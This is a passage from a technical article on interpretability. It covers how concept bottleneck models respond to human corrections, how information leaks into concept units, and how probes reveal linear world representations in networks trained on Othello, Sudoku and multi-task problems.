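Corrections also improved species accuracy on birds, but the gain was large only after several corrections. The researchers corrected related attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours, and chose the groups at random. The sequential and joint models receive unbounded scores instead of yes-or-no values, so a correction meant setting the score to a very low or very high value from the training data. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic, partly because the "true" values were again the species-level ones, so each correction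 also gave the model information about the species beyond what a person could see in the photograph.

### Why a linear predictor gained less from corrections

On the X-rays, Koh and colleagues also replaced the three-layer f with a single linear layer. The errors before correction were similar, but corrections helped less. They found this surprising and left the cause open, though they noted that the expressivity of f seems to matter a great deal. A mismatch between true and predicted values can't be the full explanation, because the effect also appeared in the independent models, where f is trained on true values.

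One plausible cause follows from the form of a linear predictor:

ŷ = v₁ĉ₁ + v₂ĉ₂ + … + v₁₀ĉ₁₀ + b

Correcting finding j changes the grade by vⱼ × (true value − predicted value), whatever the other nine findings are. If a bone spur should count for more when the joint space is also narrow, no single vⱼ is right for every knee. Even with all ten true values, the model would still have the error of the best linear fit. Before any corrections, mistakes in the predicted findings could hide this limit. The 2020 experiments did not test this explanation.

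Later results suggest the same thing but are inconclusive. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear predictor of a bird model with a sum of small decision trees, which can respond to combinations of attributes. The trees were less accurate before any corrections, at 75.9% against 79.8%, but overtook the linear predictor after three corrections, each covering up to three attributes. However, the trees also received yes-or-no values and used a different method to choose which attributes to correct, so their advantage may not come from combining attributes.

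Another limit on corrections is that they leave related concepts unchanged. If a person corrects the wing colour, a wrong back colour stays in place even when the two nearly always match. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a module that updates the remaining values after each correction. On birds, reducing concept loss tenfold took 11 corrections with the module and 23 without it.

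### Changing the background

Koh and colleagues also tested whether training on concepts makes a network less dependent on accidental cues. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so robins might always appear against the sky. They shuffled these pairings in the test images.

On this dataset, TravelingBirds, the ordinary network's species error was 0.627, and the bottleneck models' errors ranged from 0.482 to 0.496. The ordinary network had done better on the original photographs. The researchers argue that the bottleneck models did better on TravelingBirds because several species share each attribute, so during training the attribute appears against several backgrounds and no single background predicts it well. They add that the benefit depends on which concepts are used and on what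 changes between training and test.

The protection was partial, because the bottleneck models' concept error was about 0.07, twice as high as on the original photographs, and they still got the species wrong nearly half the time. The test didn't include a multitask network, so the benefit could come from training the models to name the concepts or from the bottleneck. Five years later, Shen and colleagues trained a linear bottleneck model that had an error of 0.482 on TravelingBirds, the same as the joint model of 2020.

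### Editing an ordinary network

In 2020, Koh and colleagues considered the inability to make corrections an important limitation of probing. A probe can find a direction for "bone spur" in an ordinary network, but it was unclear how to change the hidden state so that only this concept changed. One response is to freeze the network, fit a probe for each concept and train a new classifier on the probes' outputs, which then serve as the bottleneck. Good task accuracy does not validate such a model, because random directions can be nearly as accurate as directions fitted to concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, and explained that a classifier can reconstruct the hidden state from its projections onto enough random directions. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies a related problem. A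 linear concept layer followed by a linear classifier is equivalent to one linear map, so the model can become a linear probe for the class that makes no real use of the concepts. To prevent this, the paper proposes putting a ReLU between two linear layers that compute the concepts.

Laguna and colleagues instead left the ordinary network's architecture alone and edited its hidden state. Their method first fits a probe q to the hidden state z. For the concept values c′ that a user wants, it then searches for a new hidden state z′ that minimises

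λ × concept loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′)

The first term makes the probe's output on z′ match the user's values, the second keeps z′ close to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. The rest of the network then computes its prediction from z′.

With true concept values, these edits improved the predictions of ordinary networks on the synthetic data, the animals and the birds. On chest X-rays, a linear probe could decode the findings with an AUROC of 0.743, but moving the hidden state to match the true findings didn't improve the network's predictions. The network apparently did not rely on the findings along the directions the probe used.

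Laguna and colleagues then retrained only the layers after z to predict correctly from edited hidden states. This left the hidden states themselves unchanged, so the findings were no more decodable than before. But the same edits now improved the predictions, and by more than corrections did in a bottleneck model. On the synthetic data, fine-tuning with a concept loss made the concepts more decodable, but edits to the resulting multitask networks improved predictions less than edits to networks without that training.

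## What else enters a layer trained on named concepts

In the X-ray model with a weak concept loss, inserting the true findings made the grades slightly worse because of leakage. Leakage can occur even in a unit that classifies its concept with perfect accuracy, because accuracy depends only on whether the unit's output is above or below a threshold, usually 0.5. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.4 both count as "no bone spur", so the difference between them can carry other information.

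### A task that depends on two concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show this with two yes-or-no concepts, c1 and c2, and a task whose answer y is "yes" if at least one is present (c1 OR c2). They trained three bottleneck models. In the first, they trained the concept part separately and rounded its outputs to 0 or 1 before passing them on. The other two were trained jointly and passed on unrounded probabilities, one with a concept weight of λ = 1 and the other with λ = 0.01.

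In the rounded model, the unit for c1 gave values near 0 or 1 before rounding, apart from a few uncertain cases near 0.5. In the λ = 1 model, the unit's values also varied with c2 and y. In the λ = 0.01 model, their distribution looked more like that of y than that of c1. Yet the rounded model and the λ = 1 model had essentially the same concept accuracy.

Some invented values show how this is possible:

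| c1 | c2 | y | Value of the unit for c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.9 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the unit for c1 always gives the right value of c1, and a threshold of 0.25 on the same unit always gives the right value of y. The final layer could therefore ignore the unit for c2. If a person sees that c1 is absent in the second case and replaces 0.4 with the correct value, 0, the model's answer changes from a correct "yes" to an incorrect "no".

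The usual concept loss does little to prevent this when λ is small. Moving the unit from 0.1 to 0.4 when c1 is absent raises the concept loss from −ln 0.9 to −ln 0.6, an increase of about 0.41. At λ = 0.01 this adds only about 0.004 to the total loss, so any larger reduction in the task loss outweighs it.

### Two kinds of leakage

The standard definitions use mutual information. I(A;B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Ci is the true value of a concept, Ĉi the value of its unit and Y the task label, there are two kinds of leakage:

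- task leakage: I(Ĉi;Y) > I(Ci;Y)
- leakage between concepts: I(Ĉi;Cj) > I(Ci;Cj), where j is a different concept

If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the uncertainty about y is 0.811 bits. Knowing the true c1 removes 0.311 bits, while knowing the unit's value removes all 0.811, so the task leakage is 0.5 bits. The true c1 gives no information about c2, but the unit's value reveals c2 whenever c1 is absent, so the leakage between concepts is also 0.5 bits.

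Parisini and colleagues turned these differences into scores and compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. Two models had perfect concept and task accuracy on one set of generated images. When they replaced all the concept values with the true ones, one model did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short of it. Strengthening the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and training often failed when the loss's weight, λ, exceeded about 10.

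Other definitions of leakage are narrower. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) measures I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the whole concept layer has about the task beyond what all the true concepts together provide. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor from the true concepts. Both measures are zero in the example above, because c1 and c2 together determine y. They detect information from outside the concept list, but not information that has moved from one unit to another.

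### The first evidence, from 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee X-rays with only one finding in the concept layer, so that a single number had to determine the grade. They also predicted the grade from the radiologists' true value for the same finding, which gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten findings. Their single unit evidently carried much more information about the grade than the finding did.

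The sequential models, whose concept part never learned from the grades, also did at least as well as the true value for every finding. So some extra information enters the concept layer even without training on the grades, probably because an estimate that varies by degree also reflects how clear or severe the finding looks.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues traced leakage to such "soft" values, which can encode more than yes or no. They also found, as Makonnen and colleagues report, that rounding the values weakens leakage but doesn't always remove it. This may be because a model's mistakes about a concept can follow a pattern that carries information about the task.

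Margeloiu and colleagues also computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. They caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to these models, so the maps are weaker evidence than the one-finding experiment.

### The LEAK score, step by step

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage by asking whether concepts that should say little about the label predict it too well. Their LEAK score takes four steps:

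1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, weakest first.
2. Take the first concept and train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from its true values and one from the model's values. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's.
3. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three and so on, up to the full list.
4. Set negative gaps to zero, average the gaps, and divide by one minus the average F1 score of the true values, so that the maximum is 1.

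Suppose there are two concepts. The true values give F1 scores of 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second, and the model's values give 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15. The F1 scores from the true values average 0.7, so LEAK is 0.15 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.5.

Expert labels are expensive, so a popular alternative is to get concept labels from foundation models, which here are large pretrained models that handle both images and text. Debole and colleagues used the score to study this approach on generated scenes (is there a red pill-shaped object?), celebrity faces (what is the person's gender?) and the bird photographs. Within each dataset, every model had the same list of concepts.

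| Source of concept labels | Scenes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Yes-or-no answers from LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Objects detected by Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| CLIP similarity scores, used to train a concept layer | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| CLIP similarity scores, used directly | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

On faces, foundation-model labels led to more leakage than expert labels in every case, though only barely in the last row. All the models predicted gender with an F1 score of at least 0.95, even though the ones trained on foundation-model labels predicted the concepts much less accurately than the model trained on expert labels. On scenes, the two models with the lowest leakage scores had label F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.52, so their concept layers had little information about the label to leak. On birds, the model trained on expert labels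 leaked the most.

A low score can therefore mean that the concept layer is clean, that it is uninformative, or that the model doesn't use it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' two scores to four architectures. One architecture scored almost zero on both because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

Another test is to shuffle the concept labels between images and retrain the model. The labels then contain no information about the image or the task, so high task accuracy is a sign of leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and also compared accuracy before and after revealing the true concepts. A model with a concept layer trained on CLIP similarity scores leaked strongly, because its final layer extracted class information from the continuous concept values. The paper's own model, which represents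 dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage.

### A loss without a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept, but no term penalises it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still minimise the concept loss.

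Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a term that makes the unit predictable from its concept:

total loss = task loss + β × concept loss + γ × sum of (zj − target for concept j)²

Here zj is the value of unit j, and β and γ set the weights of the two added terms. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Any variation in zj among images with the same concept value now raises the loss. The model also adds random noise to each unit, which makes small differences harder to use.

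Almudévar and colleagues tested this by leaving some properties out of the concept list and measuring how much the concept layer revealed about them beyond what the listed concepts did. In generated scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, and the omitted properties were the floor and wall colours and the orientation. The table gives the percentage of the uncertainty about the omitted properties that the layer removed:

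| Model | Scenes: colours | Scenes: orientation | Scenes: task accuracy | Birds: omitted attributes | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 42.7% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Bottleneck model | 18.1% | 20.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal model, highest γ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The ordinary bottleneck model retained information about orientation, even though the researchers had classed it as irrelevant to the task. The listed concepts contain little information about an object's shape, so, given the drop to 30.1%, the bottleneck model's perfect accuracy must have come almost entirely from leaked information.

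The remedy worked much less well on photographs. On birds it removed only about a third of the extra information, though there was little to begin with. On CIFAR-10, the extra information fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is still difficult on varied data. The penalty barely lowered concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds. With a low or medium γ, the minimal models also gained the most from corrections, while correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model could increase its error.

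Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts can affect which answers. In their clothing classifier, "T-shirt" depends directly on the concept "tops" and on no other concept, so an irrelevant unit cannot influence it. Someone must specify the permitted connections. They also add an optional side-channel, a separate path for information outside the concept list, and penalise the model for relying on it too heavily.

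### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list of animal attributes omits scales, a model restricted to that list can't reliably recognise reptiles. The missing information is I(Y;X|C), the information about the label Y that the image X provides beyond the true concepts C. A model without leakage can't use this information, so it loses the accuracy the information would add.

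Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the concept layer can be split into concept-aligned parts, which a person changes when making a correction, and a residual R that meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual contains everything relevant to the task that the concept list misses.
- Localization: the concept-aligned part for Ci adds as much information about Y, given the rest of the layer, as the true Ci adds given the other true concepts. If the residual also contained a copy of the concept, the concept-aligned part would add less.

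To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term, which is the model's task loss when all its concept values are replaced by the true ones. Minimising this term provably maximises sufficiency under idealised assumptions, but there is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to emerge because using the value that a person sets is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

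The main experiment used 22 of the 112 bird attributes. A model trained with the new term and given 500 extra units with no assigned meaning reached 73.3% species accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck model without such units. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well, and the leaky one also did better across the range of corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the models' final layers. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the new term, only 2.01 matched.

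Training a network to name attributes may not be necessary for its units to match them. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no concept loss, but during training overwrote 22 of its units with true attribute values and penalised the errors it then made in predicting species. The units came to match their attributes with an average AUROC of 0.81, although the training did not directly reward this.

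This is good evidence that a model can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections. It is weaker evidence that leakage leaves the model equally interpretable. Parisini and colleagues showed that concept accuracy can fail to detect leakage at all, and five large weights reveal little about the combined effect of 500 unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain an answer either if the concept list is incomplete, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is more useful.

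The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a separate unit for task information outside the concept list, so that the named units encode only their own concepts. Localization serves much the same purpose. The two sides still disagree about whether a model meant to be understood should have such a unit.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

Four months after the defence appeared, Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored a paper that limits its conclusions. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The defence already included the caveat that conditions on the concept layer alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends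 on the final predictor.

In a hypothetical case, a residual unit marks the X-rays on which the bone-spur unit is wrong, and the final layer reverses the spur value on those X-rays. If a person corrects the spur value, the mark remains, so the final layer reverses the corrected value.

Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. With the term from the defence, correcting all 50 reduced the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point rose above its level with no corrections. They then added a penalty for any single correction that raises the loss, which reduced this share to 51.4% and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small, but a person checking a model will usually correct only a few attributes.

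### Reading a concept value and editing it

Leakage may not harm a monitor that only detects whether a concept is present, as long as the thresholded value is accurate on the inputs it will receive. The exact value is harder to trust, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 may reflect another finding or the grade itself rather than stronger evidence of a bone spur. Comparing values among inputs with the same true label for the concept can reveal this. If the values still vary systematically with the task label or another concept, they don't measure only confidence in the named concept.

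Even when a layer's concept values are accurate, they may not explain the model's decision. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. This is not on the concept list, so the tumour-grade unit may come to encode it as well. A doctor could then read the correct grade without seeing the information that determined the recommendation.

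If the doctor then corrects a wrong grade, the edit may also erase what the unit encoded about the spread. A separate residual channel would preserve that information, but it may no longer match the corrected grade. Operators therefore need to test the edits they expect to make, including corrections to only one or two concepts. In an ordinary bottleneck model, if replacing the concept values with the true ones makes predictions worse, this is strong evidence of leakage, but Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can leak even if its predictions don't get worse.

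## Othello moves and many-task networks: properties that were never named

A network can represent a property linearly without learning to name it. The best-studied example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour, so a disc can change colour many times during a game.

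### A network that sees only moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares where players had placed discs, with no boards, colours or rules, and the model was trained only to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions. The researchers also trained a model without any games that began on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That model's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

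Whether a move is legal depends on the discs already on the board, so Li and colleagues tested whether the hidden states represented the board. For each square, they fitted a probe to predict whether it was black, white or empty. At the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer of their own were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not linearly.

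"Emergent World Representations" then tested whether the model used its representation of the board. The researchers adjusted the hidden states at the last position, over several layers, until the non-linear probe reported a board with one square changed. They compared the new board's N legal moves with the model's top N predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

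### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model with different labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer:

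| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common state | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The colour of a disc is an exclusive-or of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. If a researcher probed only positions where black was about to move, the "mine" direction would work as a probe for black discs. It fails over a whole game because the colour it picks out switches at every move. The country feature in the BlueDot network had the same structure, with the food feature in place of the player's turn.

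"Mine" and "yours" suit the task better than black and white because the same rule then applies to both players. A move is legal if it traps a line of "yours" discs between the new disc and another "mine" disc. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, which separates the two players' moves without using their colours.

To test whether the model used these directions, the researchers added them to the hidden state. Adding the "mine" direction for a square should make the model predict moves as if the player owned the disc there. Flipping discs this way reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with Li and colleagues' more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The board is therefore linearly represented, although nobody trained the model to output it.

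A failed linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher tested for the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The network represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity used in the law of gravity.

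A linear probe could also identify which discs the latest move had flipped, a property that a person might not think to look for, with an F1 score of up to 97.1%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs reduced the average error from 1.686 to 0.486, so this direction affected the predicted moves.

### How much of the board the model needs

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later confirmed the linear result and reported that the mine-or-yours probe succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

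The 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states, also have a structure of their own. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each state, and combines them:

score(square s, state c) = r_s · B f_c

Here r_s is the vector for the square, f_c is the vector for the state, and B is a matrix that the probe computes linearly from the hidden state. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Edits based on it gave almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The ordinary linear directions could also be recovered from its parameters. "D3 is mine" and "D3 is empty" therefore share a component for the square, which separate probes don't show.

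Researchers agree less about whether the model maintains a complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than their probes could read the whole board. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game. When few squares are empty, simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves.

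In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained Othello models to output the board. When a predicted board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board, so the models had recovered only as much of the board as they needed for those moves. In another test, they retrained models on small datasets that gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. A model that based its answers on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708.

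These results are compatible with the accurate linear probes. A probe that is 99.6% accurate per square gets an average of 0.26 squares wrong per board, so up to about a quarter of the boards could contain a mistake. More importantly, Vafa and colleagues tested what a model learns from new training, while the probes and edits tested what a frozen model contains and uses. A model can represent the board linearly to predict moves without relying on that representation for every new task it learns.

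### Sudoku: rows instead of cells

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) found a similar mismatch between the obvious labels and a model's own variables. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Each move names the contents of one cell, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. No token states whether a row already contains a 9.

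Just after the model read a puzzle's clues, linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or 3 × 3 box were perfect in the middle layers for all 243 combinations of digit and region. These variables are useful because in Sudoku a digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box.

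Kniazev and Fijalkow then took cases where the model was about to place a digit in a cell, and edited three directions at once so that the hidden state marked that digit as already present in the cell's row, column and box. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases, so it was using these directions.

### Locating a point with yes-or-no questions

The game experiments show that naming isn't necessary, but they don't say when an unnamed variable will become linear. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove a result for a simpler setting. Each trial has a hidden point x with D coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5. At each of 20 time steps, the network receives a noisy measurement of the point, scrambled by a fixed non-linear function. At the end it must answer many yes-or-no questions at once, each of the form

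is c·x > b?

The numbers c and b define a boundary, which is a line when D = 2, and the network has to output which side of it the point is on. The boundaries are random, and none of the outputs is a coordinate.

Suppose there are two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and two questions:

- Is x₁ + x₂ > 0?
- Is x₁ − x₂ > 0?

Because the measurements are noisy, the best possible network gives probabilities instead of certain answers. Each probability should be close to 50% when the network's estimate is near a boundary and close to 0% or 100% when it is far away, so the probability reveals the distance to the boundary.

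If its estimates of the sum and the difference each have a standard error of 0.1, a 97.7% "yes" to the first question puts the sum two standard errors above the boundary, at 0.2. An 84.1% "yes" to the second puts the difference one standard error above, at 0.1. The coordinates follow from simple arithmetic:

x₁ = (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15

x₂ = (0.2 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.05

With only the first question, every point with a sum of 0.2 would produce the same answer, so x₁ could not be recovered. Recovering it requires questions whose boundaries point in different directions. More questions about the sum, such as whether x₁ + x₂ > 0.3, wouldn't help, because their boundaries are all parallel.

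This also explains why the coordinates are represented linearly. The score for each answer is a linear function of the last hidden state and is nearly proportional to the distance from the boundary. Adding the two scores therefore gives a linear probe for x₁, and subtracting them gives one for x₂.

### The theorem and its assumptions

For any number of coordinates, the probability of a "yes" is

P(yes) = Φ(k√t / σ)

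where k is the distance from the best estimate to the boundary, t is the number of measurements, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving this for k gives one distance per question, and enough distances determine the point, much as distances from several phone masts determine a position. Vafidis and colleagues assume that:

- the network gives exactly the right probability for every answer;
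- the measurements are noisy, and the scrambling doesn't destroy any information;
- every boundary is linear in the hidden coordinates;
- there are at least D questions, and their boundaries point in enough directions to span all D dimensions.

Under these assumptions, the last hidden state must contain the best available estimate of every coordinate. If the output uses a standard S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, a linear probe can recover this estimate almost exactly. When there are many more random questions than coordinates, the directions for different coordinates are nearly perpendicular.

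The noise is needed because, without it, a perfect network would answer every question with 0% or 100%. Those answers depend on which side of the boundary the input is on, but not on how far it is from the boundary. In the experiments, training with more noise made the coordinates easier to decode, even though the networks answered the questions less accurately.

The theorem covers only the state that feeds the output layer, as does the guarantee for a correctly named property. It also describes a perfect network, so Vafidis and colleagues trained real networks to see whether they come close.

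### Decoding points from a region the probe never saw

They froze each trained network and fitted a linear regression to predict the coordinates from its hidden state. For D = 2, they fitted the regression on three quadrants of the plane and tested it on the fourth, which is harder than testing on held-out examples from all four quadrants.

With two coordinates, recurrent networks, which update one hidden state at each time step, reached a median r² of 0.96 on the quadrant left out when fitting the regression, and 0.97 when the regression was fitted on all four. An r² of 1 would mean perfect prediction, but the noise in 20 measurements limits even an ideal network to about 0.976.

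The researchers then increased D and varied the number of questions. With fewer questions than coordinates, the regression did badly on unseen regions. The recurrent networks improved once the number of questions reached D, abruptly when D was small and more gradually when it was large. Small one-layer transformers were almost perfect once the number of questions reached D. The number of questions needed therefore grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the number of regions grows exponentially.

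### When more tasks do not help

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, had earlier found a similar result in networks without a time dimension. Their inputs were scrambled versions of five hidden variables, and in each task the network again had to report which side of a random boundary the variables lay on. They fitted linear classifiers and regressions on one half of the space and tested them on the other. The classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy once the network had learned eight tasks, and the regressions exceeded an r² of 0.8 with nine.

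A linear probe could already decode the variables well from the scrambled input, but only in the half of the space where the researchers had fitted it. Training on many tasks mainly made the same linear rule work in both halves. An ordinary held-out test would have missed most of this change.

These networks received no added noise, so the noise that Vafidis and colleagues' proof assumes is not required in practice. Johnston and Fusi offer an explanation based on training. The correct answers to many linear questions about five variables are strongly correlated and vary mainly along about five dimensions. Gradient descent strengthens the part of the hidden state that matches those dimensions, because that part helps with all the tasks at once.

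If so, tasks with unrelated answers should not have this effect. Johnston and Fusi tested this by dividing the space of variables into a grid and randomly assigning "yes" or "no" to each cell. These grid tasks all depend on the same five variables, but each in its own arbitrary way. A network trained on 15 of them did not recover the variables in a form that generalised well. When they combined 15 linear tasks with more than 45 grid tasks, the network still represented the variables in a strongly linear way, so a minority of suitable tasks can be enough.

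*On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning* (Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues, 2021) used smoother non-linear tasks on three sets of images with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. Ten randomly initialised neural networks turned these factors into ten numbers, and the researchers trained an image network to predict all ten. On most measures, its hidden state separated the factors better than those of untrained networks or networks trained on one task. The results did not clearly show that separating the factors improves performance on the tasks.

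This is weaker evidence for linear structure, because the measures mostly test whether different entries of the hidden state track different factors. A network can fail such a test and still have a linear direction for each factor, spread over many entries. Vafidis and colleagues found this mixing in their networks, where single units often responded to both coordinates.

Together, the experiments suggest that an unnamed variable becomes linearly represented when the training tasks depend on it in enough different ways and those ways share a structure. Othello roughly fits this condition. A disc on one square can affect the legality of moves in several directions, always by the same rule. However, the theorem doesn't cover Othello, because the rule for a legal move is not a linear boundary.

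Training on a single task has nearly the opposite effect. When Johnston and Fusi trained a network on one question, its hidden states collapsed onto a single dimension that separated "yes" from "no", and the five variables could no longer be decoded well. An auxiliary loss on one named variable should therefore do little to make the other variables decodable.

### One question at a time

The number of tasks can also be misleading if the network answers them separately. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the two questions from the example above, about the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂. This time, the network answered only the question indicated by an extra input.

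The network developed a separate line of states for each question, in different regions of its hidden space. One line apparently tracked the sum and the other the difference. Neither line contained both coordinates, so a probe could not recover them. The same two boundaries are enough for a probe to recover both coordinates when the network has to answer the two questions together.

Johnston and Fusi also trained networks on examples that gave the correct answer for just one task. The variables still became linear, so the problem isn't that each example has only one label. These networks needed 11 tasks instead of 8 for the classifiers to reach 90%, and 14 instead of 9 for the regressions to reach an r² of 0.8. The input did not indicate which answer the training would check, so the network had to compute all of them.

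Language models usually answer one question at a time, given in the prompt. If the question comes before the text, a model can process the text for that question alone. If the question comes after the text, variables that help answer many questions should have an advantage, unless the model computes what it needs only after reading the question, as with word length in the spelling experiments.

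## Three small models whose hidden layers were trained on labels

In the multi-task experiments, variables became linearly represented as a by-product of training on other questions. Designers who want a particular variable in a particular layer can add an auxiliary loss that trains that layer on labels for the variable.

In *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts*, Li, Zia and colleagues (2018) trained networks to locate an object's parts in three dimensions. They trained earlier layers to predict properties such as the object's orientation and later layers to locate the parts. These networks did better than multitask networks that predicted everything from the last layer.

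They use a tiny network to explain why such labels can help. Suppose the correct rule is

y = ReLU(ReLU(3x − 2) − 7)

and the training data contain only x = 1, 2 and 3, for which y is 0. The wrong rule y = ReLU(3·ReLU(x − 1) − 10) also gives 0 for all three, but at x = 4 it gives 0 instead of 3. Labels for the inner ReLU would expose the mistake, because its correct values are 1, 4 and 7, while the wrong rule produces 0, 1 and 2. The labels help here by ruling out a wrong solution, whether or not they make anything linear.

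### Predicting the next moment in Flappy Bird

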